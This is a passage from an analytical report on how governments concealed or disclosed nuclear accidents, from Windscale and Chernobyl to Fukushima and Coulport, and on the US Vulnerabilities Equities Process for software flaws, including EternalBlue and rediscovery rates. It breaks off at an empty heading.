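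On 8 November, according to Hansard (1957), Macmillan promised the House of Commons "the fullest possible information" and announced a "less technical version" of the Penney committee's report. He said there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property. He also assured MPs that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the civil power stations being built, and thanked a Labour MP who had mentioned their value as exports. When another MP asked for completely independent investigators in future, Macmillan replied that practically all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

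Congress changed the law in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a nuclear agreement that July. Nobody can say whether publishing the full report on the 1957 Windscale fire would have prevented either.

In 1988 Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, said that the newly released papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire, and that the government had published four White Papers within a year of it (Hansard, 1988). He was partly right, because the shortened version did explain the basic cause. But readers could not compare it with the original until the release. Even then, the government withheld a limited number of papers, and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, declined to list them (Hansard, 1988).

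In Pozen's terms, the Penney report was a shallow secret, because the public knew it existed and MPs could ask for it. Kyshtym, at least outside the Soviet Union, was much closer to a deep secret, meaning one that people don't know is being kept.

### Accidents with bombs

Nuclear accidents also happened away from reactors and waste tanks. During the 1960s the United States kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, and some of the bombers crashed.

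| Accident | What happened | What officials said early on | What they held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A B-52 bomber broke up and two bombs fell to the ground | A bomber had crashed with nuclear weapons, which posed no danger | How close one bomb came to exploding (known in detail from 2013) |
| USS Ticonderoga, Pacific, December 1965 | A jet carrying a bomb rolled off an aircraft carrier and sank with its pilot | Nothing about a bomb | The loss of the bomb (until 1981) and its true location (until 1989) |
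| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A B-52 collided with a refuelling plane, and four bombs fell | Within days, that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons | That one bomb was missing (until 2 March 1966) |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | A B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice | Almost at once, that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons | Denmark's earlier secret consent to nuclear weapons in Greenland (until 1995) |

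The Air Force had little choice but to announce the Goldsboro crash because local people could see the wreckage, though they couldn't see inside the bombs. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb had failed, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo through a freedom-of-information request, and The Guardian published it in 2013. The physicist Ralph Lapp had published a similar story in 1962, but readers couldn't tell whether to believe him without the official records.

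The Ticonderoga accident had no witnesses outside the Navy. When the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1981, it said the bomb had sunk more than 500 miles from land. In 1989 researchers working with Greenpeace used Navy records to show that the ship had been about 80 miles from a Japanese island, on its way from Vietnam to the port of Yokosuka. Japan's stated policy barred nuclear weapons from the country, so the true position raised the question of what the ship had been carrying when it docked. The false distance hid that problem for another eight years. The obvious explanation is that the Navy wanted to protect the alliance with Japan, but this is inferred from the circumstances, because the Navy, unlike Macmillan, did not write down its reason.

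The Americans had less control on foreign soil. At Palomares, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. Spanish villagers and foreign reporters watched as American troops spent weeks removing contaminated soil and ships searched offshore. The US still took more than six weeks to admit that a bomb was missing. It had a real security reason, since the Soviet Union would have liked to find an American hydrogen bomb, but by March the size of the search had made the denial rather pointless. The Navy recovered the bomb in April.

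The Thule crash also scattered plutonium, and Danish scientists and workers joined the clean-up. Denmark officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory, so the Danish government also faced awkward questions. It said that it did not permit them in Greenland either. But in 1957 the prime minister at the time, H. C. Hansen, had let the Americans know that he would not object. Both governments kept this secret for 27 years after the crash became public.

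In this small sample, officials admitted accidents abroad sooner than the one at sea, but Goldsboro suggests that location mattered less than what outsiders could see. Officials acknowledged aircraft fires and contaminated fields but withheld the state of a safety switch, the position of a ship and the terms of a private understanding between allies.

### The official lists

In 1981 the Pentagon published short descriptions of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Its definition of an accident included the loss of a weapon, radioactive contamination, the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon, and any actual or implied public hazard. Readers could learn from the Goldsboro entry that one bomb broke apart and that no explosion occurred, but not that a single switch may have prevented one.

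Internal records that Schlosser obtained cover at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents, involving some 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968. Fewer than one in twenty of these can be on the 1981 list, even though it covers twelve more years.

Many of the extra entries were minor, such as bombs that crews dropped while loading them, and some wouldn't count as accidents under any sensible definition, so the longer list doesn't show that the Pentagon hid hundreds of near-catastrophes. But engineers learn a lot from small failures, and if a public list leaves them out, outsiders can't judge how often a serious one nearly happened. The definition of an accident determined much of what the public could learn, as it does with the OECD's separate categories of AI incidents and hazards.

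### Which motives do the documents support?

The best-supported reason for hiding accidents is protecting an alliance. Macmillan recorded this motive in his diary, and the Danish government kept Hansen's message secret for almost four decades. The Windscale papers also show concern for reputation, and the CIA's wish to stay out of the nuclear debate shows a milder form of it.

The evidence that governments hid accidents to protect a programme's funding is weaker. Batten argues that the Authority controlled compensation after Windscale to protect itself from unrealistic claims, and MPs were clearly thinking about export sales. Neither shows that anyone decided to hide the accident for financial reasons.

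Protecting technical secrets is the hardest motive to judge, because the need was often real at first. An account of how a bomb's safety switches failed could have helped someone trying to set one off. But in 1966 the US retired the type of bomb that fell at Goldsboro, and Jones's memo stayed secret for more than four decades after he wrote it. Britain never restarted the Windscale piles, yet the Penney report remained closed for thirty years.

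In terms of the earlier model, the security loss from disclosure shrank as the technology went out of use, while the embarrassment of having kept quiet grew, if anything. Officials who reviewed the secret later therefore had less security reason to keep it but more personal or political reason. Jones's memo came out only because somebody asked for it, but the Windscale papers came out on schedule because a law opened most government records after thirty years, whether or not a minister wanted to explain them.

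## What brought other nuclear accidents into the open?

The fallout from the Kyshtym accident landed inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government hid the accident for decades. In April 1986, fallout from Chernobyl, a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, blew across the Baltic to Sweden, and the same government admitted the accident less than three days after it happened. Other nuclear failures came out because an insider talked or a journalist used freedom of information law. A few accidents were visible to everyone, and the open question was how bad they were.

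### Chernobyl, hour by hour

Times below are in Moscow time, two hours ahead of Sweden. The account of Soviet events comes mostly from archive research by the journalist Adam Higginbotham (in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*). The account of Swedish events comes from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) and a chronology by Laka, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre.

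| Moscow time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 April, about 01:23 | Reactor 4 explodes during a test |
| 26 April, after 10:00 | The plant's director signs a report that badly understates the radiation |
| 26 April, 20:00 | Ukrainian ministers secretly order preparations to evacuate Pripyat, the plant's town |
| 27 April, afternoon | The evacuation begins, about 36 hours after the explosion |
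| 28 April, about 09:00 | An engineer's radioactive shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant |
| 28 April, 12:30 | Swedish local radio reports a suspected leak at Forsmark |
| 28 April, about 15:00 | Swedish defence researchers report that the source is a reactor, probably in the Soviet Union |
| 28 April, 21:00 | Soviet television reads out a short statement |

Forsmark's managers at first wrongly assumed that one of their own reactors was leaking and sent most of the staff away. Sweden therefore told the public about the supposed leak within three and a half hours of the first alarm.

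The researchers worked out the real source with help from Sweden's network of air samplers, which was meant for detecting nuclear weapons tests. The mix of radioactive substances on the Stockholm filter pointed to a reactor, and they used wind data that the weather service sent automatically each morning to trace the air back to Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. That left five candidate sites, including Chernobyl. Radiation had started to rise at some Swedish stations on 27 April, so Sweden's instruments could have detected the accident a day earlier. But the institute had no particular reason to look, and began collecting those readings systematically only after the Forsmark alarm.

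According to Schmemann's New York Times report, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear power, and all three said they had no explanation. The officials who answered may have been lying, or may not have known about the accident. The head of the KGB told the Soviet leadership that day that only a small circle of people knew about it.

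He said it at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Nobody mentions Sweden in the published excerpts, the Soviet Politburo's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), although Sweden is usually said to have forced the admission. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said they should issue a statement quickly, several members agreed, and nobody argued against it. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The excerpts don't give the hour of the meeting, but a member quoted a radiation reading from 9 that morning, about when the alarm went off at Forsmark. The Politburo could well have decided to make an announcement before any Swede had called.

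The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) instead describes an information blackout that lasted until international pressure forced "a grudging admission". The two accounts are compatible if the leaders expected outsiders to detect the accident and the Swedish questions then led them to disclose it sooner. In the earlier model, disclosure depends on the government's estimate of *p*, the chance of outside detection, which Dobrynin evidently put close to 1.

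Ignorance caused some of the delay. The energy ministry's first report to the leadership said that the fire was out and that the town didn't need to be evacuated, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). But by the afternoon of 27 April the government was busing tens of thousands of people out of Pripyat, so ignorance can't explain the delay on the second day.

The statement was also less candid than Gorbachev had proposed. He had wanted to say there had been an explosion, but it said only that a reactor "was damaged". It gave no date, no radiation levels and no advice. Tass, the state news agency, followed it with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States. Many people in Kiev, 80 miles from the plant, learned of the accident from the television news (Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*).

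On 29 April the Soviet government called the accident a disaster and said that two people had died. That figure was correct at the time, but after two days of silence the government couldn't get people to believe it. UPI (1986) carried an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000 deaths, and an American intelligence memo called the figure of two "preposterous".

### What the Soviet government still hid

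Outside detection showed that a reactor had blown up, but it couldn't show why, or how much radiation Soviet citizens had received. On 21 May the deputy health minister ordered Ukrainian hospitals to falsely record a nervous complaint, with no mention of radiation, for patients who had been exposed but did not have acute radiation sickness.

By July the Politburo knew that the reactor's design was partly to blame, along with the operators (Savranskaya, 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*). The KGB then circulated a list of 26 secret topics, starting with the true reasons for the accident. In August Soviet experts gave a long report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, in Vienna. It blamed mainly human error, although Western specialists who read it told the Los Angeles Times that it also conceded technical flaws (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet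 Report Concedes*). The Soviet public never got to read it, according to the CIA, so foreign engineers learned more about the reactor than the people who lived near others of the same type.

A decree of September 1987 withheld almost all data on contaminated soil, water, forests and farm animals. The worst details emerged only as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In December 1991 Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, saw workers loading the deputies' archives into cars. She rushed to copy the secret minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group, using a newspaper's copier after an official refused to let her use the parliament's. The minutes, which she published in 1992, include advice to mix one part contaminated meat with ten parts normal meat in sausages and tins, and to spread it around the country. They also record that on 8 May 1986 the health ministry raised the permitted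 radiation dose tenfold. Yaroshinskaya argues that this explains why thousands of patients were soon declared well enough to leave hospital.

Also in 1992, the IAEA's safety advisers revised their account of the cause of the Chernobyl accident and put much more weight on the reactor's design. The Soviet government had first admitted the accident six years earlier, less than three days after it happened.

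### Detection without an admission

Europe's monitoring stations picked up another unexplained rise in radioactivity in March 1987. West Germany thought the cause was probably an accident at a nuclear plant, and European officials suspected the Soviet Union. Tass called the allegation a "provocative fabrication" (Los Angeles Times' *Tass Denounces Reports of Soviet Radiation Leak*).

A much better documented case began in late September 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The levels were harmless. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances too, so specialists suspected a plant that processes used fuel. In November France's radiation-safety institute placed the likely source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published readings almost a thousand times the previous month's level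 from a station near Mayak, the site of the Kyshtym explosion. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, denied that any of its plants was responsible.

In 2019 a large international team led by the French scientist Olivier Masson combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the release came from the southern Urals, most likely from Mayak. Russia has never accepted this, although it had joined the post-Chernobyl convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents.

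In the model, outside detection is all or nothing, but here outsiders could prove that a release had occurred and could only infer who had caused it. There was no wrecked building for satellites to photograph and no town to evacuate, so denial did Russia little harm. The plant may have hidden the release from Moscow, in which case the central government may at first have repeated a denial that it believed.

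An explosion on 8 August 2019 at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, was harder to deny. The defence ministry said that day that a liquid-fuelled engine had blown up, two people had died and radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation on its website but later deleted the notice. On 10 August Rosatom acknowledged that five of its staff had died while working on an engine with a radioactive power source. American officials later said a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. Doctors in Arkhangelsk said nobody had warned them that some of their patients were contaminated.

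Two Russian stations in the network that checks for nuclear tests under a test-ban treaty stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more followed on 13 August. Their operators blamed communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally arguable because the treaty isn't in force. Four stations that might have detected the plume are unlikely to have developed technical faults within four days by chance. If the aim was to avoid attention, it failed, because the organisation that runs the network confirmed the outages and newspapers around the world reported them. But outsiders still lost measurements that might have identified the device, so a government that hosts the instruments has some control over *p*.

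### Insiders: the TEPCO inspection records

Cracks inside a reactor don't set off radiation alarms in other countries. In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for the American firm General Electric, found a badly cracked steam dryer in a reactor at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. He later said TEPCO had wanted the evidence removed from an inspection video. In 2000, after leaving General Electric, he wrote to the Japanese nuclear regulator.

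The regulator gave the whistleblower's name to TEPCO and asked the company to do its own investigation of the allegation. The reactors kept running for two more years. In August 2002, the regulator finally announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified records in 29 cases, some of which involved cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

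TEPCO is a private company, so the government was not hiding its own accident. But the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it treated the informant as a problem for the company to manage. That would have discouraged anyone else at TEPCO who was thinking of writing a letter. In 2007 the company admitted to many more falsifications, and to a probable uncontrolled chain reaction that it had kept quiet since 1978. Many workers must have known about some of these incidents, but the first scandal had not exposed them all.

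### Accidents in plain sight

Nobody had to expose the accident at Fukushima Daiichi that followed the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Television cameras filmed a reactor building exploding the next day. But people couldn't see that the fuel in three reactors had melted.

On 12 March a spokesman for the regulator said that a meltdown might be under way, and the regulator soon replaced him at its briefings. By 14 March TEPCO had estimated that 55% of the fuel in one reactor was damaged, and its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5%. But TEPCO kept calling it "core damage" and did not concede a meltdown until May.

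For years TEPCO said it had lacked a clear definition of "meltdown" at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident. The company manual that defined the word came to light in February 2016 because Niigata prefecture, which has another TEPCO plant, kept asking questions. That June, a panel appointed by TEPCO and led by the lawyer Yasuhisa Tanaka reported that the company's president in 2011 had told staff not to say "meltdown". An employee had passed a vice-president a note to that effect during a press conference on 14 March 2011. TEPCO's president in 2016 apologised and accepted that the public was justified in calling it a cover-up.

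The panel presumed that the instruction came from the prime minister's office, but this claim is weak because the panel didn't interview the prime minister, Naoto Kan, or his chief spokesman, and both denied it. There is better evidence that the government withheld predictions of where fallout would go. Officials passed these computer predictions to the American military on 14 March but published none until 23 March. In the meantime, some evacuees moved into the path of the plume. Officials said the predictions were unreliable because nobody knew how much radioactivity was escaping. That was true, but it hadn't stopped them from giving the predictions to the Americans.

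At Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, a reactor lost cooling water at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The company that ran it declared an emergency and told the state within about three hours, and a local radio station had the story by 8:30. Later official statements were less reliable. The lieutenant governor announced that everything was under control, then said later that day that the company had misled him. On 30 March officials misunderstood a radiation reading from above the plant, and federal regulators advised an evacuation. The governor told only pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, but about 144,000 people left. Over the weekend the regulators warned of a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor, which was impossible because there was no free oxygen for the hydrogen to burn with.

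When the Three Mile Island reactor failed in 1979, nobody knew that about half its core had melted. Engineers first saw the damage in 1982, when they lowered a camera into the reactor and found a large hole where fuel should have been. The full account took about as long to emerge as Chernobyl's, but for a different reason. A presidential commission in 1979 described an atmosphere of "almost total confusion". In 1981, congressional staff argued that plant managers had held back signs of the accident's severity on the first day. The nuclear regulator's own investigators, however, found that nobody had withheld information on purpose.

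A false statement is therefore poor evidence of concealment unless someone can show what the speaker knew. At Fukushima, that evidence was the 55% estimate, the 5% definition and the note. At Three Mile Island, the conflicting answers came mostly from people with bad instruments, and officials corrected themselves in public within hours or days. Openness doesn't guarantee a satisfied public either. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection noted that people were not always happy with its information on Chernobyl "in spite of complete openness".

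### Information law: Coulport

In August 2019 a pipe burst at Coulport, the Scottish depot where the Royal Navy stores Britain's nuclear warheads. Up to 15 cubic metres of water flooded a building where staff had worked with tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, for over 30 years. The water probably ran through an open drain into Loch Long, where people swim and fish. Nobody sampled it until the next day, when most of it had gone, and nobody found that it was radioactive for ten days. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency said the contamination was very low and blamed poor maintenance. These details come from The Ferret's *Loch polluted by radioactive waste from nuclear bomb plant*.

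By 2020 the navy had told SEPA, an independent office, about the flood. But SEPA has no legal power over the Ministry of Defence on radioactive matters. The navy promised 23 improvements but made slow progress on many of them, and two more pipes burst in 2021.

The Ferret, an investigative news site, asked SEPA in October 2019 for unpublished material on any radioactive problems at Coulport and the nearby submarine base at Faslane. The broad wording helped because outsiders didn't know there had been a flood. The request then spent years in SEPA's backlog, partly because of Covid and a cyber-attack. SEPA dealt with it in 2024, along with a second request for later documents, but withheld most of the files.

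SEPA's security argument was serious. The files described weaknesses in the site's systems, and SEPA said terrorists and activists could combine harmless-looking details to choose a target. It also said that the official threat level meant an attack was likely, and that an attack would endanger people living nearby.

David Hamilton, the Scottish Information Commissioner, read the withheld documents and ruled on both requests in June 2025. To justify withholding them, Scottish law required a real and substantial risk of harm from their release. He found most of the material unspecific and procedural, and was not convinced that releasing it threatened "anything other than reputations" (Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision Notice 147/2025* (2025)). He let SEPA withhold building names, exact locations and the timing of repairs, which he agreed could help an attacker.

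SEPA had also claimed that releasing some files would harm its ability to conduct criminal or disciplinary investigations. Hamilton pointed out that the ministry is exempt from the rules in question, so SEPA could never bring such a case against it (Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision 148/2025* (2025)). SEPA had not told The Ferret that it had one of the documents, which the ministry had marked sensitive.

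SEPA had until 28 July to comply. The ministry then said it hadn't had time to review everything and that there "may (or may not)" be further security concerns, and Hamilton gave it another week (Scottish Information Commissioner's *Compliance with Decisions 147/2025 and 148/2025* (2025)). The Ferret's *Navy made legal threats to try and keep nuclear pollution secret* reports that the navy sent SEPA 130 emails over nine working days and repeatedly warned of legal action. Hamilton accepted a few small redactions and said he had not felt pressured. The ministry said its intervention was legitimate and that there had been no unsafe release. SEPA published 33 files on 5 August 2025, six years after the flood.

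A similar dispute had the opposite result the next year. The Ferret had asked the ministry itself to describe six "nuclear site events" at Faslane in 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026 the UK's separate Information Commissioner, who covers ministries in London, let the ministry withhold all the descriptions, though he found that it had missed its deadlines (Information Commissioner's Office's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026)). The Ferret's *Trident problems hidden in ‘more volatile world’* reports that he cited worsening international security and accepted that potential aggressors could use the descriptions to disrupt the submarine force. In 2018, however, the ministry had released outlines of some of the more serious incidents at the same base.

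The UK legal test is only whether disclosure would "adversely affect" national security, which is easier to meet than Scotland's test. That may explain the difference, but the Faslane events were also more recent, and more of the detail may have been dangerous to release.

### The cases compared

The table covers the main accidents in this section and the previous one. "Detectable from outside" means people beyond the operator's control could have noticed something without inside help. A "full account" means the main fact that officials had held back, or had not known, became public. Several entries are judgement calls.

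| Case | Operator | Detectable from outside? | Witnesses | Days to first public admission | Years to full account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Soviet state | Barely | Thousands, unable to publish | About 11,600 | 32 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | UK public authority | Yes | Staff, farmers | A few | 30 |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | US Air Force | Yes | Local people | 1 or less | 52 |
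| USS Ticonderoga, 1965 | US Navy | No | Crew only | Over 5,500 | 23 |
| Palomares, 1966 | US Air Force | Yes | Villagers, reporters | A few | Under 1 (missing bomb) |
| Thule, 1968 | US Air Force | Yes | Danish workers | About 1 | 27 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private company | Yes | Staff, local people | 0 | About 6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | Yes | Thousands | 3 | 6 |
| TEPCO records, from 1989 | Private company | No | Staff, contractors | About 4,700 | About 18 |
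| Fukushima, 2011 | Private company | Yes | Television audiences | 0 (about 60 for the meltdowns) | 5 |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Probably Russian state | Yes | Unknown | No admission | None yet |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Russian state | Yes | Local people, doctors | 0 (2 for the radioactive source) | None yet |
| Coulport flood, 2019 | Royal Navy | No | Staff, regulator | About 2,200 | 6 |

In eight of the nine cases that outsiders could detect, someone in authority admitted the accident within days. In the other four cases, the admission took between six and 32 years. Witnesses made less difference than one might expect. Thousands of people saw the effects of Kyshtym but had no way to publish what they knew. Being detectable by outsiders did little to speed up full accounts, which took decades for Goldsboro, Thule and Windscale.

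If detectability made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 143 tries. But that calculation assumes a random sample, and the table, like all evidence on concealment, leaves out the accidents that stayed hidden. Most of those were probably hard to detect, so the true gap between the two groups may be even wider. There may also be small releases that outsiders could have detected but didn't, which would narrow the gap.

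Severity also complicates the comparison, because a big release is easier to detect and also forces a government to evacuate towns or ban milk, which is hard to do in secret. Windscale's operators had to stop milk sales whether or not anyone abroad was measuring radiation. Thirteen cases are too few to separate those two effects from each other, or from the effects of the type of government, the decade, or whether the operator was a company or an armed force. The table can't include the six events at Faslane, because the ministry has confirmed that they happened but not what they were.

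## How do governments decide whether to reveal software flaws?

The Scottish regulator withheld most of the Coulport files because a description of a weakness can help an attacker. Software flaws raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one flaw can exist in hundreds of millions of computers. A government that finds a flaw in somebody else's software can also use it to spy, which gives it a motive for secrecy that it doesn't have with a burst pipe.

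Some governments have written procedures for deciding whether to use a software flaw or get it fixed. The United States has separate, mostly stricter rules for flaws in its own systems.

### Why keep a flaw secret?

A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the maker does not know about. An intelligence agency with a zero-day can break into a target's phone or network because no patch exists. If the agency tells the maker, the maker sends a fix to everyone, including the target. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, the product's other users stay exposed too.

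Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, had previously run the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. He said the government needed to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). He also called weighing the risks and benefits of each flaw a vital federal responsibility.

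### How the American process works

The US procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means different agencies' interests in a flaw. It dates from 2010, but the government released a redacted copy of the original rules only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the fuller charter published that November to demands for openness after a leak of NSA hacking tools.

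Under the charter, an agency must submit any flaw that is "newly discovered", meaning since February 2010, and not publicly known. It doesn't have to submit a badly configured device, or a product whose designers gave it no security in the first place. The process then runs as follows:

1. The agency notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting it.
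2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency that claims an interest has five business days to agree or object.
4. If it objects, the agencies have seven business days to reach a consensus.
5. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It meets monthly, or sooner if it needs to.
6. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council's committees.

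When a flaw is to be disclosed, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days if possible. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

The board has ten members: the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, plus the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense. Several members have more reason to worry about banks or power grids than about espionage, so the vote isn't a formality. But every member belongs to the executive branch, and none represents the public or the software's makers.

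The charter's criteria cover four kinds of interest. For defence, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work, which depends partly on whether another method would achieve the same result. The other two interests are relations with industry and with other countries, and the board considers how these would suffer if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

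The board has options between full disclosure and silence. It can advise people on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, tell allies about it in secret, or limit the government's own use of it.

Two exceptions weaken the process. Agencies can leave out flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners and flaws involved in certain sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. Agencies report these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

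The FBI had already shown how an agency could avoid review through a purchase. In 2016 it paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it couldn't submit the flaw to the VEP because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore use a flaw without knowing enough to disclose it, and has some reason to buy on those terms.

### The released figures

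The charter calls for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and in 2019 Congress required yearly reporting by law. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that agencies had reconsidered. ODNI does not know how many makers patched their flaws, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

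The ten reconsidered flaws suggest that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. They also mean that the government had known about them since at least the previous year, while the software's makers had not.

The appendix doesn't say how many flaws agencies submitted or how many they excluded from review. According to Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified version must give both numbers to the congressional intelligence committees. Without them, readers can't tell whether the 29 new disclosures were nearly all of about 32 submissions or less than a tenth of 300.

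In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them. The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were. An agency could disclose ten minor bugs, keep one that gives access to every Windows computer, and still report 91%.

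### EternalBlue

Attackers used EternalBlue, an NSA tool, to break into a great many Windows computers. It exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network and let an attacker take over a machine without its user clicking on anything.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announces that it has NSA hacking tools |
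| January 2017 | The group advertises a set of Windows tools for sale |
| Early 2017 | The NSA reportedly warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, malicious software that uses EternalBlue, spreads around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses it too |

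The attackers behind WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

The NSA kept the flaw for about five years and disclosed it when it had good reason to think someone else had the tool. This fits the earlier model, in which silence loses most of its value once exposure looks close to certain. The warning still helped, because Microsoft released a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool and 59 days before WannaCry, though many organisations hadn't installed it by then.

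If a patch had come out in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to install it instead of two months, although disclosure doesn't protect people who ignore patches. The board's criteria include the chance that adversaries will "acquire" knowledge of a flaw, which covers theft. To estimate that chance, an agency has to judge its own security, and the NSA had presumably not expected the Shadow Brokers. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the charter came out amid concern about the government losing control of tools that attackers then used.

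### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Even if nobody steals a secret flaw from an agency, other people may find it on their own. The more often this happens, the more an agency exposes its own citizens to attack by keeping flaws secret. Two studies from 2017 estimated very different rates of rediscovery.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied records of more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that develops exploits. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since made public. In a typical stockpile, outsiders had disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. Exploits and their flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years.

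In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public data instead. They collected records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library, and looked for bugs that more than one person had reported independently. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. On Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days.

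The gap grows over time. The table below assumes that each yearly rate stays constant, which is a simplification.

| Yearly rate | Chance of rediscovery within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 44% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56% | 80% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67% | 89% |

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could count only public discoveries, so their figure is probably too low, because it misses any flaw that a foreign intelligence service also found and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products that many researchers search at the same time, often for rewards and with similar tools, so the bugs in their sample may be easier to find than those a spy agency keeps. However, people usually stop looking for a bug once it is patched, so their method misses those who would have found it later.

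RAND's sample is the closer match for the flaws a government would want to keep, and 5.7% is best treated as a minimum. Both estimates also predate AI systems that search code for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

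Similar models searching the same code will probably often find the same bugs, though more discoveries don't prove more rediscoveries. If the yearly rediscovery rate rose to 50%, a flaw would have a 3% chance of staying secret for five years. In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel (2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to how the US keeps flaws for offensive use. His view deserves some weight because he oversaw the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

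### Britain and China

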